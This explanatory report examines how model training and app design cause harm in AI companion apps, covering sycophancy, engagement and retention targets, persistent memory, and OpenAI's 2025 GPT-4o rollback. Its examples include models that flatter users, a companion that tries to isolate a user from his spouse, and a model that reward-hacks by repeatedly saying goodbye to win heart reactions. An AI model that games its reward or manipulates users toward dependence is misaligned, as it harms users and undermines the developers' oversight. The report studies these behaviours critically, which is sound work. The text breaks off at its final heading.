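# Product design and model training as causes of harm in AI companion apps

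## What a companion app is made of and who controls each part

AI companion apps let a person chat, by text or voice, with an artificial character that plays a friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are among the best known. The number of active apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 by July 2025, according to a count cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026). Many people have also come to treat general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as companions (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026, *CompanionSim*).

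Some users say these characters comfort them. Others have become dependent on them, withdrawn from other people or sunk deeper into delusions, and lawsuits have followed the suicides of several young users, including 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. When a conversation goes badly, the fault may lie in the model layer or the app layer, or the harm may require both. The model layer is the trained network and the training that shaped it. The app layer is everything around the network: instructions, characters, memory, settings, interface and notifications. The model developer trains the network and the app operator runs the product. Sometimes they are the same company.

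### One message, from keyboard to notification

Suppose a user types to Leo, a devoted boyfriend character, "My sister says I talk to you too much. I think she's just jealous of us."

Before the user's message reaches the model, the app adds other text to it. The system prompt comes first. It contains the operator's instructions, which the user usually never sees, and may set rules such as staying in character or giving a helpline number if the user mentions suicide. The app also adds a persona, which describes the character the model is to play. The operator's staff write some personas, and on many platforms users write and share their own.

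The app then adds memories. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system as one that extracts short snippets from earlier conversations, retrieves those relevant to the new message, and inserts them into the text for the model. If the user complained about their sister in March, a line saying so may now appear above today's message. The user supplied the information, but the operator decided what to keep, how to condense it and how much to retrieve.

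Tolan, a voice companion from the company Portola, rebuilds the whole text it gives the model at every turn, according to OpenAI's *How Tolan builds voice-first AI with GPT‑5.1* (2026). That text includes a summary of recent messages, a persona card, retrieved memories, guidance on tone and live signals from the app. A science fiction writer on Portola's staff drafted the characters. A parallel process tracks the emotional tone of the conversation and adjusts the delivery, and a nightly job deletes trivial memories and resolves contradictions. The research prototype in *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026), a memory companion for older adults, similarly combines one of four personas, a conversation guide, a seven-part packet of memories and sometimes a nudge at every turn.

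All this text matters because the network itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. It gets everything Leo "remembers" about the sister, and everything that makes the character Leo, from the text it has just received.

The model then generates a reply piece by piece. Its training determines how likely each continuation is, given the text so far. The developer chooses what the network first learns from and, more importantly, how it is post-trained. Post-training is a later round that often uses human ratings to shape how the model behaves in conversation. Because people tend to rate agreement highly, the model can learn to agree with users. The operator still chooses which model to call and can sometimes set how much randomness to allow.

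The user may never see the chat model's reply. An app can request several candidates and have a reward model, a second model trained to predict what users or raters will like, choose among them. Suppose the chat model is about as likely to write "She doesn't understand what we have" as "Maybe she misses you." A reward model that favours replies that keep people talking could pick the first every time, without any change to the chat model. A filter may also block or replace a reply; *CompanionSafe* (2026) develops a guardrail of this kind for risks particular to companions. The operator usually runs the reward model and the filter, though a developer that sells access to its model may add its own filter.

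The text then appears in an interface that the operator designs. Replika shows the character as an animated figure in a room and keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did while the user was away. If our user does not return that evening, the app may send a notification in Leo's name. The operator sets the timer and the default, but the model may well write the words. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined nudged people to log in regularly, for example by expressing worry after an absence.

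Sorting such features by layer is difficult. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances in which the five apps presented their characters as humanlike. They traced 67 to the interface and 84 to text or images that a model generated, and could not place the other 20. Not all of the 84 belong to the model layer as defined here, because a character's claim to feel lonely may come from a persona card that describes it as lonely. Users have even more trouble identifying the layer responsible. One person interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) deleted a companion on the app Nomi after it "spontaneously developed" a sexual fetish. The study classes such cases as platform failures because participants attributed them to the platform's design, but a model update, a stray memory and an edited persona would all look the same to the user.

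### Who owns which layer

Meta owns both the model and the apps behind its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company started from its own Llama 3.1 model and produced 15 successive versions for these apps. Meta decides on the training, system prompt, filters and notifications, although users create many of the characters.

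Portola rents the model behind its companion app, Tolan, from OpenAI. Tolan sends the text it has assembled to GPT-5.1 through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call another's. Portola controls nearly everything around the model but cannot access its internal workings.

Character.AI began by training its own models but has moved towards adapting open ones, whose developers publish the trained weights (the numbers that training sets) for others to run and alter. In August 2024 it announced that it would make greater use of other companies' models alongside its own and devote more resources to post-training, according to a statement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, later said that it relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, as Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI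 Company Gives Up on AGI* reported. An app can therefore switch from its maker's own model to another company's without changing its name, so an investigator needs the date of a harmful conversation to know whose model was used.

| Part | One company owns both layers | App calls another company's model | App adapts an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training on text | The company | Model developer | Model developer |
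| Post-training | The company | Mainly the model developer | Model developer, then app operator |
| Which model answers | The company | App operator, from what the developer offers | App operator |
| System prompt and memory | The company | App operator | App operator |
| Personas | The company and its users | App operator and, in some apps, users | App operator and, in some apps, users |
| Filters and choice among replies | The company | Either or both | App operator |
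| Interface and notifications | The company | App operator | App operator |

The layers are harder to separate once an operator retrains a model. If an operator post-trains Llama on conversations its users enjoyed, the resulting weights are partly Meta's work and partly the operator's. If the adapted model flatters users, either round of training may be the cause. To find out which, an investigator would have to compare the released model and the adapted one inside the same app.

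Meta's training process shows how a product goal gets into a model's weights. Nie and colleagues explain that the company trained a model on live traffic to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a given reply, and used its predictions to help select training examples. The reward models also received the system prompt and the character's instructions when scoring each reply. Because this process put the product's goal into the model itself, turning off every notification would not remove it.

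An operator can also change how the model layer behaves without changing any weights, by choosing among models. On the podcast Latent Space, a member of the team behind the companion app Chai described evaluating 20 to 50 models a day and ranking them by how engaging users found them. If more flattering models tend to rank higher, the app becomes more flattering, even if the people who trained those models didn't intend it. Users notice when the models change. When Character.AI withdrew some models and introduced one called PipSqueak 2, a feedback thread drew about 1,000 comments, nearly all hostile, according to 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*. The complaints were about the model, including that it was overdramatic, though people who comment on such threads are not a representative sample of users.

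A model can also make the app layer more powerful. OpenAI reports that Tolan's next-day retention, the share of users who come back the following day, rose by more than 20% after personas running on GPT-5.1 went live. Portola's staff said that layered instructions that had once needed workarounds now took effect as written. The size of the increase should be treated with caution because the figure comes from a supplier's promotional page, compares before with after without a control group, and does not separate the effect of the new model from that of any changes to the personas. Still, it is plausible that the better a model follows a persona card, the more the card's contents matter.

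### Sycophancy, companion dynamics and harm

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. A popular narrower definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues, covers answers that match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. This definition fits a false claim about medicine well enough, but it fits our user's remark about the sister poorly because nobody in the conversation knows whether she is jealous.

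*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for identifying sycophancy that does not depend on a factual error. The user must give a cue, the reply must shift towards it, and the shift must reduce the reply's "epistemic integrity", for instance by leaving a premise unexamined or omitting a relevant alternative. "Of course she's jealous, what we have is rare" meets all three conditions, while "That sounds painful. What did she actually say?" is just as warm but does not. Applying the third condition takes judgement, and the rule has been tested only in a 48-item pilot. It is also narrower than the definition above, because it leaves out replies that keep their epistemic integrity but still work against the user.

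Results depend on how sycophancy is defined. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, recount that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of a set of models in a test of explicit agreement with users' factual positions, but as the least sycophantic in a test of face-saving behaviour.

A single reply can be sycophantic, but companion dynamics such as attachment, dependence, isolation or a shared delusion build up over many chats. One sympathetic answer about a user's sister does no damage, but fifty that side against her might. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, argue that safety tests which score one reply at a time miss these patterns. They also distinguish three things: turning to a chatbot for emotional support, which need not be a problem; overreliance, which is compulsive or exclusive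 or erodes the person's autonomy; and the harm that may follow.

Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour linked to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations, and observable harm to the user or the user's relationships in 10.5%. Only 9.8% of the users' turns contained such a behaviour. The transcripts came from volunteers, and the researchers had removed those that consisted solely of role-play. Where usable timestamps existed in the wider sample, the median chat history spanned under two and a half hours. Half of those histories could hardly show a dependence that takes months to form, so the rates are weak evidence of how common it is.

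Companion dynamics can arise without sycophancy. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that his marriage was unhappy and that he was really in love with the chatbot. The chatbot was flatly contradicting Roose, and such contradiction from a trusted companion could isolate a person as surely as flattery. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, use this exchange to illustrate a trait they call high attachment anxiety, meaning neediness, jealousy and distress when the user spends time elsewhere.

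Knox and colleagues distinguish causes, traits and harms. A trait is a property of the companion, and sycophancy is one. Causes are what give the companion that trait. The paper works from a common list of eight:

- the digital nature of the companion
- training data that expresses the trait
- misaligned optimisation objectives, such as maximising engagement
- commercial incentives
- short product-design cycles
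- the lack of settled norms for relationships with AI
- design for believability, so that users suspend disbelief about the character's feelings
- design that serves what users want now over what they would want on reflection

Harms are the effects that matter in themselves or nearly so, among them lower emotional well-being, reduced autonomy, poorer human relationships, deception and death.

Some causes of harm can act through more than one layer. Training data belongs to the model, but an engagement objective can act through training, the reward model that picks replies, or the notification schedule, and commercial incentives influence all of these. The jealous companion, for example, may have learned jealousy from fiction and online forums, or the user may have picked a jealous character, such as the "possessive boyfriend" that Character.AI has hosted. The jealousy looks the same on the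 screen in both cases, so seeing it is not enough to identify the cause.

Knox and colleagues say a companion harms people if it leaves them worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Both comparisons are useful, but only the second bears on the layers, because it leads us to ask which part the better design would change. They present their causal links as hypotheses and drew some of the traits partly from science fiction, so their scheme is best treated as a list of things to test. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists emotional dependence, reinforced harmful beliefs and reported self-harm among the concerns, and predicts that the risks will vary with the user group, the use and the design of the software. How much each link matters therefore probably differs from case to case.

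### Changing one layer at a time

The basic way to separate the effects of the layers is to change one and keep the other fixed. If two different models receive the message about the sister with the same persona and memories, any consistent difference in the replies comes from the models. If a tester keeps the model but deletes the persona, any consistent difference comes from the persona. A test like the second, which removes or switches off one part and keeps the rest the same, is called an ablation.

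Bensal and colleagues gave each of five models the same earlier conversation, either as a full transcript or as snippets that a commercial memory system had extracted from it, and then asked the same question. The models were more sycophantic with the snippets. Since each model stayed the same, the increase must have come from how the app layer handled the earlier conversation.

Comparisons between a chatbot's public app and the same company's API are rougher, because the two differ in several ways at once: the app adds instructions, memory, safety mechanisms, and routing that may send a message to a different model. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, while another model played a user drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories. GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice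 as intense through the API as in the ChatGPT app. With GPT-5 the difference was much smaller, and the harmful behaviour was more intense in the app.

Klem and Peters gave four newer chatbots accounts of interpersonal conflicts, one message at a time, and found the apps generally more sycophantic than the APIs. DeepSeek was a large exception. It told both sides of the same quarrel that they were in the right in 82.3% of cases through its API and in 43% through its app. The two studies do not contradict each other, since they differ in their models, the length of the conversations and what they count as sycophancy. Both are evidence against any general claim that the app layer makes a model better or worse, because its effect depended on the model.

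Holding a layer fixed is also difficult. Kirgis and colleagues had to assume, from OpenAI's documentation, that the app and the API ran the same model. When they tested one API model again two months later, its behaviour had reversed. An outsider who repeats a harmful conversation may therefore be testing a different model with the same name.

Identifying which layer caused a harm matters because it determines who can fix it. Portola could rewrite a persona card in an afternoon. If GPT-5.1 caused the harm, Portola could add instructions or a filter, or switch suppliers, but only OpenAI could retrain the model. If a harm occurs only when both layers contribute, changing either one might be enough, and it may make sense to start with the easier change.

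Regulators also have to choose where to place a duty. California's companion chatbot law requires companies to remind users that the chatbot is not human, which any operator can do in the interface. It also requires protocols to prevent the chatbot from producing suicidal content. An operator that rents its model can meet this requirement only through the instructions and filters it controls, or by relying on its supplier. How EU law classifies companion apps remains unsettled. Rauh and colleagues treat them as "AI systems" under the AI Act, while Knox and colleagues think the rules for general-purpose models might apply instead.

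The layer at fault can determine which company a family should sue, and on what legal theory. A family claiming that a company designed its product carelessly must identify a design decision, which may have been a training objective at one firm or a default setting at another. If one company owns both layers, the family would sue the same company either way, but would need training records to show a fault in the model and product records to show a fault in the app's design. However, the terms of service of all five apps that Rauh and colleagues reviewed contained clauses implying that users alone are responsible for how the service functions, including what the model writes and their own safety.

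## How user ratings and retention metrics shape the model

After its first training on text, a language model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions or keep a friendly tone. Post-training corrects this, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example replies and trains the model to write similar ones. In preference training, the developer trains the model on judgements about which of several replies is best. Researchers have usually blamed preference training for sycophancy, and it gives a company an easy way to train the model towards a product goal.

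Preference training starts with comparisons. Suppose a rater reads two replies to the user whose sister objects to Leo: "Of course she's jealous, what we have is rare" and "That sounds painful. What did she actually say?" The rater picks one. Once the developer has many thousands of such choices, it trains a reward model to give every reply a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts how raters would choose. In the standard formula, the probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B is

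P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even split. If raters choose the flattering reply 55% of the time, its score comes out about 0.2 higher.

The chatbot then writes replies to practice prompts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for drifting too far from the starting model. With that penalty, ideal training multiplies the original odds of A against B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). If the chatbot was at first equally likely to write either reply about the sister, and β is 0.1, it ends up writing the flattering one about 88% of the time. In this invented example, a slight majority among raters becomes a strong tendency in the chatbot because training maximises the score rather than reproducing the raters' disagreement.

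This can happen even if raters don't want flattery. They may pick the first reply because it is livelier or sounds more like a boyfriend, but the reward model receives only their choice, not their reason for it.

### How strongly raters favour agreement

The classic evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from the company's public preference data and had GPT-4 label them on 23 features, such as whether one reply was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which reply the rater had preferred. It was right on 71.3% of pairs it had not seen, about as good as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most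 predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful replies.

Sharma and colleagues also found that optimising replies against the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. For comparison, they added a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input. Selecting replies with this altered version produced more truthful ones, so the original version had scored some less truthful replies above more truthful ones that the chatbot could already write. They concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause of sycophancy.

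Two studies from autumn 2026 weaken the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn it from them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta, examined three sets of human preference data and counted agreement as a fault only where the user's claim did not deserve it. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which comes from annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

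The two datasets differed more on one kind of claim than their averages suggest. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Users of companion apps often make interpersonal claims, for example about a quarrel with a sister. Chatbot Arena's voters were ordinary users choosing the reply they liked, and an app that collects reactions from its own customers gets roughly the same kind of data. Who the raters are and what they are asked may therefore matter more than any general human taste for flattery.

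In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They tested three open models, whose developers had released a copy after each stage, on three sycophancy benchmarks. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the score before preference training was at least 92% of the score afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. Validation of the user's feelings and avoidance of direct advice rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers also looked for training examples that activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, and datasets about personas tended to score high.

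These results are good evidence that removing preference training would not remove sycophancy, but weaker evidence that training on preferences is harmless. The models were small, at three to eight billion parameters, and larger models had written a sizeable share of the fine-tuning examples. Those larger models had been through preference training themselves, so they may have passed raters' preferences on to the small models, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The study also did not test what happens when a company trains on reactions from people who use its chatbot for companionship.

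Such people may well reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without labels and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, and they tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate three-week experiment, people assigned to the sycophantic chatbot reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those assigned to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small and the measure was exploratory, but the result suggests that ratings collected at the end of a chat can favour a chatbot whose longer-term effects are worse.

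### Training for warmth

A developer can also make a model more sycophantic without asking anyone to rate its replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to make each reply warmer, with more empathy and validating language, while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

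The researchers tested the original and warm versions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. On average, the warm versions were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on the medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, and 12.1 points when the message combined a wrong belief with an emotion. Users of companion apps send messages of that last kind more often than most people do, though the researchers caution that messages combining personal disclosure with a factual question may be rare in practice.

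Fine-tuning can weaken a model's general abilities, so the researchers checked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but most of the effect remained after adjusting for length. In the most informative check, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning itself is unlikely to be the cause.

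The researchers also put the warmth instructions in three models' system prompts without changing the weights. Accuracy often fell again, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b when users stated wrong beliefs, but the effect was generally smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. An operator that rents its model and writes "be warm and supportive" on a persona card may therefore still see a milder loss of accuracy.

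Scoring can also push a model towards warmth. Developers increasingly replace human raters with another language model, which scores replies against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The team trained copies of a small Llama model against 20 such rubrics, and other copies against rubrics for the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and was still growing at the end. The team had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects,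 so the result shows that such rubrics can increase sycophancy but not how often they do.

### Training on what users do

Paid raters are slow and expensive, but an app with many users continuously records whether its users reply, press a button for a different answer, leave a heart, or come back the next day. Each of these can serve as a rating.

By 2023, the companion app Chai, whose team ranks new models by engagement, was also using records of user behavior to train models. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) say they aimed to develop chatbots that "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention". They started with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They then trained small reward models on logs of Chai's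 conversations. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation after a given reply, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the retry button, and a third whether both would happen.

At each turn the chat model wrote four replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The chat model's weights did not change. Chai randomly assigned new users to one of the three reward models or to the plain chatbot, with at least 10,000 users per group, and followed them for 30 days. The figures below are changes relative to the plain chatbot.

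| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies retried | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative gains, with margins of error of about 4.5 points. If 10% of the comparison group was still using the app on day 30, a 30.3% increase would mean that about 13% of the other group was.

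The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. Avoiding bad replies seems to have brought users back more than offering gripping ones did. Tests with star ratings are consistent with this. A reward model trained to predict ratings of at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened them by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error.

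That makes the experiment harder to use as evidence of harm. GPT-J was a weak model by today's standards, and some of the gain may have come from filtering out nonsense. The study did not measure sycophancy, attachment or well-being. The paper is also unfinished, with the letter X in place of some numbers. The experiment does show that a company can choose a behavioural target, train a small model to predict it, and bring back substantially more users without changing the network that writes the replies.

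To help separate the effects of different layers, Chai also compared its own chat model with Pygmalion, a differently fine-tuned version of GPT-J, with and without the reward model. Pygmalion alone lengthened conversations by 16.4%, the reward model alone by 36.9%, and the two together by 54.3%. The separate gains add up to 53.3%, so there was no sign of an interaction effect, an extra outcome that appears only when two causes are present together. Harm may not follow the same pattern as conversation length, but the test shows that an operator can collect this kind of evidence on its own platform.

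Meta trained the chat model itself on user reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team used the Love reaction, a heart emoji that people could add to replies from Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Only about one reply in a thousand received one. The team preferred this signal to others partly because it correlated with retention. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The hearts may not explain the retention, since people who gave them may have liked the product from the start.

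The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict Love reactions, then trained three variants of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. The weight on Love was zero for the baseline, 0.1 for the moderate variant and 0.3 for the aggressive one. In a live test with at least a million prompts per variant, Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate variant and 28% with the aggressive one. The 28% increase took the rate from about 0.10% of replies to 0.128%.

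Few people clicked the Love reaction, but everyone who talked to the retrained models got the changed style. Replies became more positive and used more exclamation marks. Scores on the helpfulness reward fell by 4% in the moderate variant and 16% in the aggressive one, and safety scores fell as well. The gains in Love reactions were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores because people rarely react to a refusal with Love. The team left those examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to offset them.

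The aggressive variant also learned to exploit the score, a failure known as reward hacking. People often leave a heart on a pleasant goodbye, so the model began saying goodbye when users weren't leaving. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate variant and 2.8% in the aggressive one, which in some conversations said it turn after turn. Both retrained variants asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A target of continued conversation, like one of Chai's, would presumably push a model towards more questions and hooks. "Engagement" is therefore too vague a description of a training goal to predict its effects, and an investigator needs to know exactly which event earned the reward.

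### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users complained that ChatGPT now praised almost any idea, and some posted examples in which it supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

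OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, described the withdrawn update as overly flattering or agreeable. A passage reproduced on the company's forum under the title *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, because users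 sometimes favour agreeable replies.

This account of an interaction is plausible, but OpenAI did not publish the test that would confirm it, which is training the same update without the thumbs signal. Neither explanation gives the weights OpenAI assigned to the different signals. Saying that thumbs-up buttons caused the episode is therefore too strong, though they are the one specific change the company singled out.

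OpenAI said it had seen cases in which stored information about a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad increase. Memory involves both the model layer, where the model is trained to use memories, and the app layer, where ChatGPT inserts them into a conversation. OpenAI's explanation does not separate the effects of changes to each.

The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions before release. A small A/B test, which compares versions on live users, suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but its release process included no evaluation for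 sycophancy. It had to weigh the users' approval against the testers' unease, and it decided to ship the update, which it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI used thumbs data from users to help train the model and, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, in the A/B test that helped clear it for release. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. The A/B test could have detected a model that users disliked, but it was badly suited to detecting one they liked for the wrong reasons. The testers' judgement was more independent, but OpenAI overruled it.

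On Sunday night, OpenAI first responded to the fault in the model's weights by changing the system prompt, part of the app layer, because it could do so within hours. It has not published measurements of how much the new prompt helped before it restored the old model, so it is unclear from this episode how far instructions can compensate for bad training.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would be better than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings if the company measures satisfaction directly. If it uses retention instead, the problem would remain in another form, because people return to products they have become dependent on as well as those that serve them well.

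### A product decision stored in the weights

Chai and Meta each decided which user behaviour they wanted more of, and both used a reward model to pick the best of four replies written by a model. Chai's app sent the chosen reply to the user. Han and colleagues' training runs at Meta used it to update the model's weights. The effect of Chai's decision was therefore in the app layer, where the company could switch it off, while the effect of Meta's was in the model layer.

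A retention target is therefore a product decision that can affect the model's behavior through its weights. An investigator who looks for commercial goals only in the app will miss it, and one who sees the flattery as a property of the model might treat it as an accident of machine learning that nobody chose. It is better to record both where the effect is found and who set the target that produced it.

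Every training target is a product decision, including accuracy. But an accurate answer to a medical question nearly always serves the person who asked, whereas a return visit the next day may or may not. The further a target can diverge from the user's interests, the more it matters that someone chose it and what they knew about the divergence.

The way to undo a metric's effect depends on whether the company used it to train the model or only to choose among candidate replies. If the metric shaped training, its influence stays in the model's weights after the company stops collecting it, and remains there when another company runs the model. To find that influence, an investigator needs the training records, especially the reward signals, how heavily each one counted, and the data behind them. If the metric only selects replies, its influence ends when the operator switches off the selector,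 and logs of the rejected candidates would show what the user could have read instead.

Using a metric to approve releases is easier to overlook, because no reward model has to score replies during training or conversation. The company builds several models by any method, tests them on users, and keeps the one that performs best. Chai did this in *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), comparing whole chat systems by retention and time spent over 30 days. If each winner becomes the starting point for the next version, any advantage that flattering candidates have in these tests will build up. Han and colleagues found that their reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate of Love reactions across ten earlier models. They proposed using the score to block releases that would lower that rate, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.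 The evidence of this kind of influence is in launch reviews and the candidates that the company rejected.

One company can use a metric in all three ways, which can make the result hard to trace, as in Chai's product. For each reply, its 2024 system chose at random among three chat models, each with a reward model that selected its replies. A user who believed they were talking to one character was reading text from three models. To find out why a particular message appeared, an investigator would need a log of which model wrote it and what the alternatives were.

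A companion app can also inherit the effects of a training target that its operator didn't choose and may not know about. This can happen when a developer trains a model on feedback from its own chat product, then sells access to the same weights to the company that builds the app.

### What is known of current practice

Chai, Meta and OpenAI have described their methods in some detail, though not always for the models they run today. In May 2025 OpenAI said that its reward signals included correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems of behaviour or personality block a launch even when the A/B test results look good. Meta's work on its character chatbots used a predictor of whether the user will carry on talking, so behavioural signals have entered the training of at least one major company's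 companion products. Outsiders cannot calculate from these accounts how much users' approval has shaped a current model.

Outsiders can still measure how the finished models behave. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or rewritten from real ChatGPT conversations. Another model checked the replies for faults including flattery, deference, tactics to prolong the conversation, and offers to stand in for human relationships. Among models released in September 2026, xAI's Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of checks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. Grok-3, released 19 months before Grok-4.7, failed 67.3%. A developer can evidently reduce these behaviours a great deal between versions, although the test does not identify which changes in training reduced them.

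The open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen failed around 60% of the checks, with no clear improvement from one version to the next. Companion apps that adapt open models may therefore start with a model that flatters users more than the best closed models do, even before the operator adds a persona or further training. The test used ordinary chat messages and did not ask the models to play companions, so it is only weak evidence of how a finished companion app behaves.

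## How persistent memory changes what the model says

Preference training can make a model tend to agree with its user. Persistent memory, the notes an app carries over from earlier chats, gives the model more of the user's opinions to agree with, and the user may not notice this.

### From a conversation to a note

In the first step of a memory system, called extraction, a language model reads a conversation and writes short statements about the user. The system stores these statements, retrieves the ones that seem relevant to a new message, and usually gives them to the chat model as a list of memories.

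Products carry out these steps differently. Mem0, a commercial system that other companies can build into their apps, stores plain sentences. MemOS attaches details such as dates, and Zep stores a network of linked facts. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT may extract memories at every turn and Claude at the end of a session. System prompts obtained by outsiders suggest that such assistants usually skip the retrieval step and put the same set of memories at the start of every conversation.

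An app could instead give the model the full transcript of past conversations. This costs more, and the transcript of a long relationship may not fit in the model's context window, but it includes what the chatbot said. Suppose that in March our user told Leo their sister was jealous, Leo answered "Maybe she misses you", and the user was unconvinced. In June, a model given the transcript would have both the complaint and Leo's alternative explanation. A model with a memory system might have only the sentence "User believes their sister is jealous of the relationship".

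### How notes change correct answers

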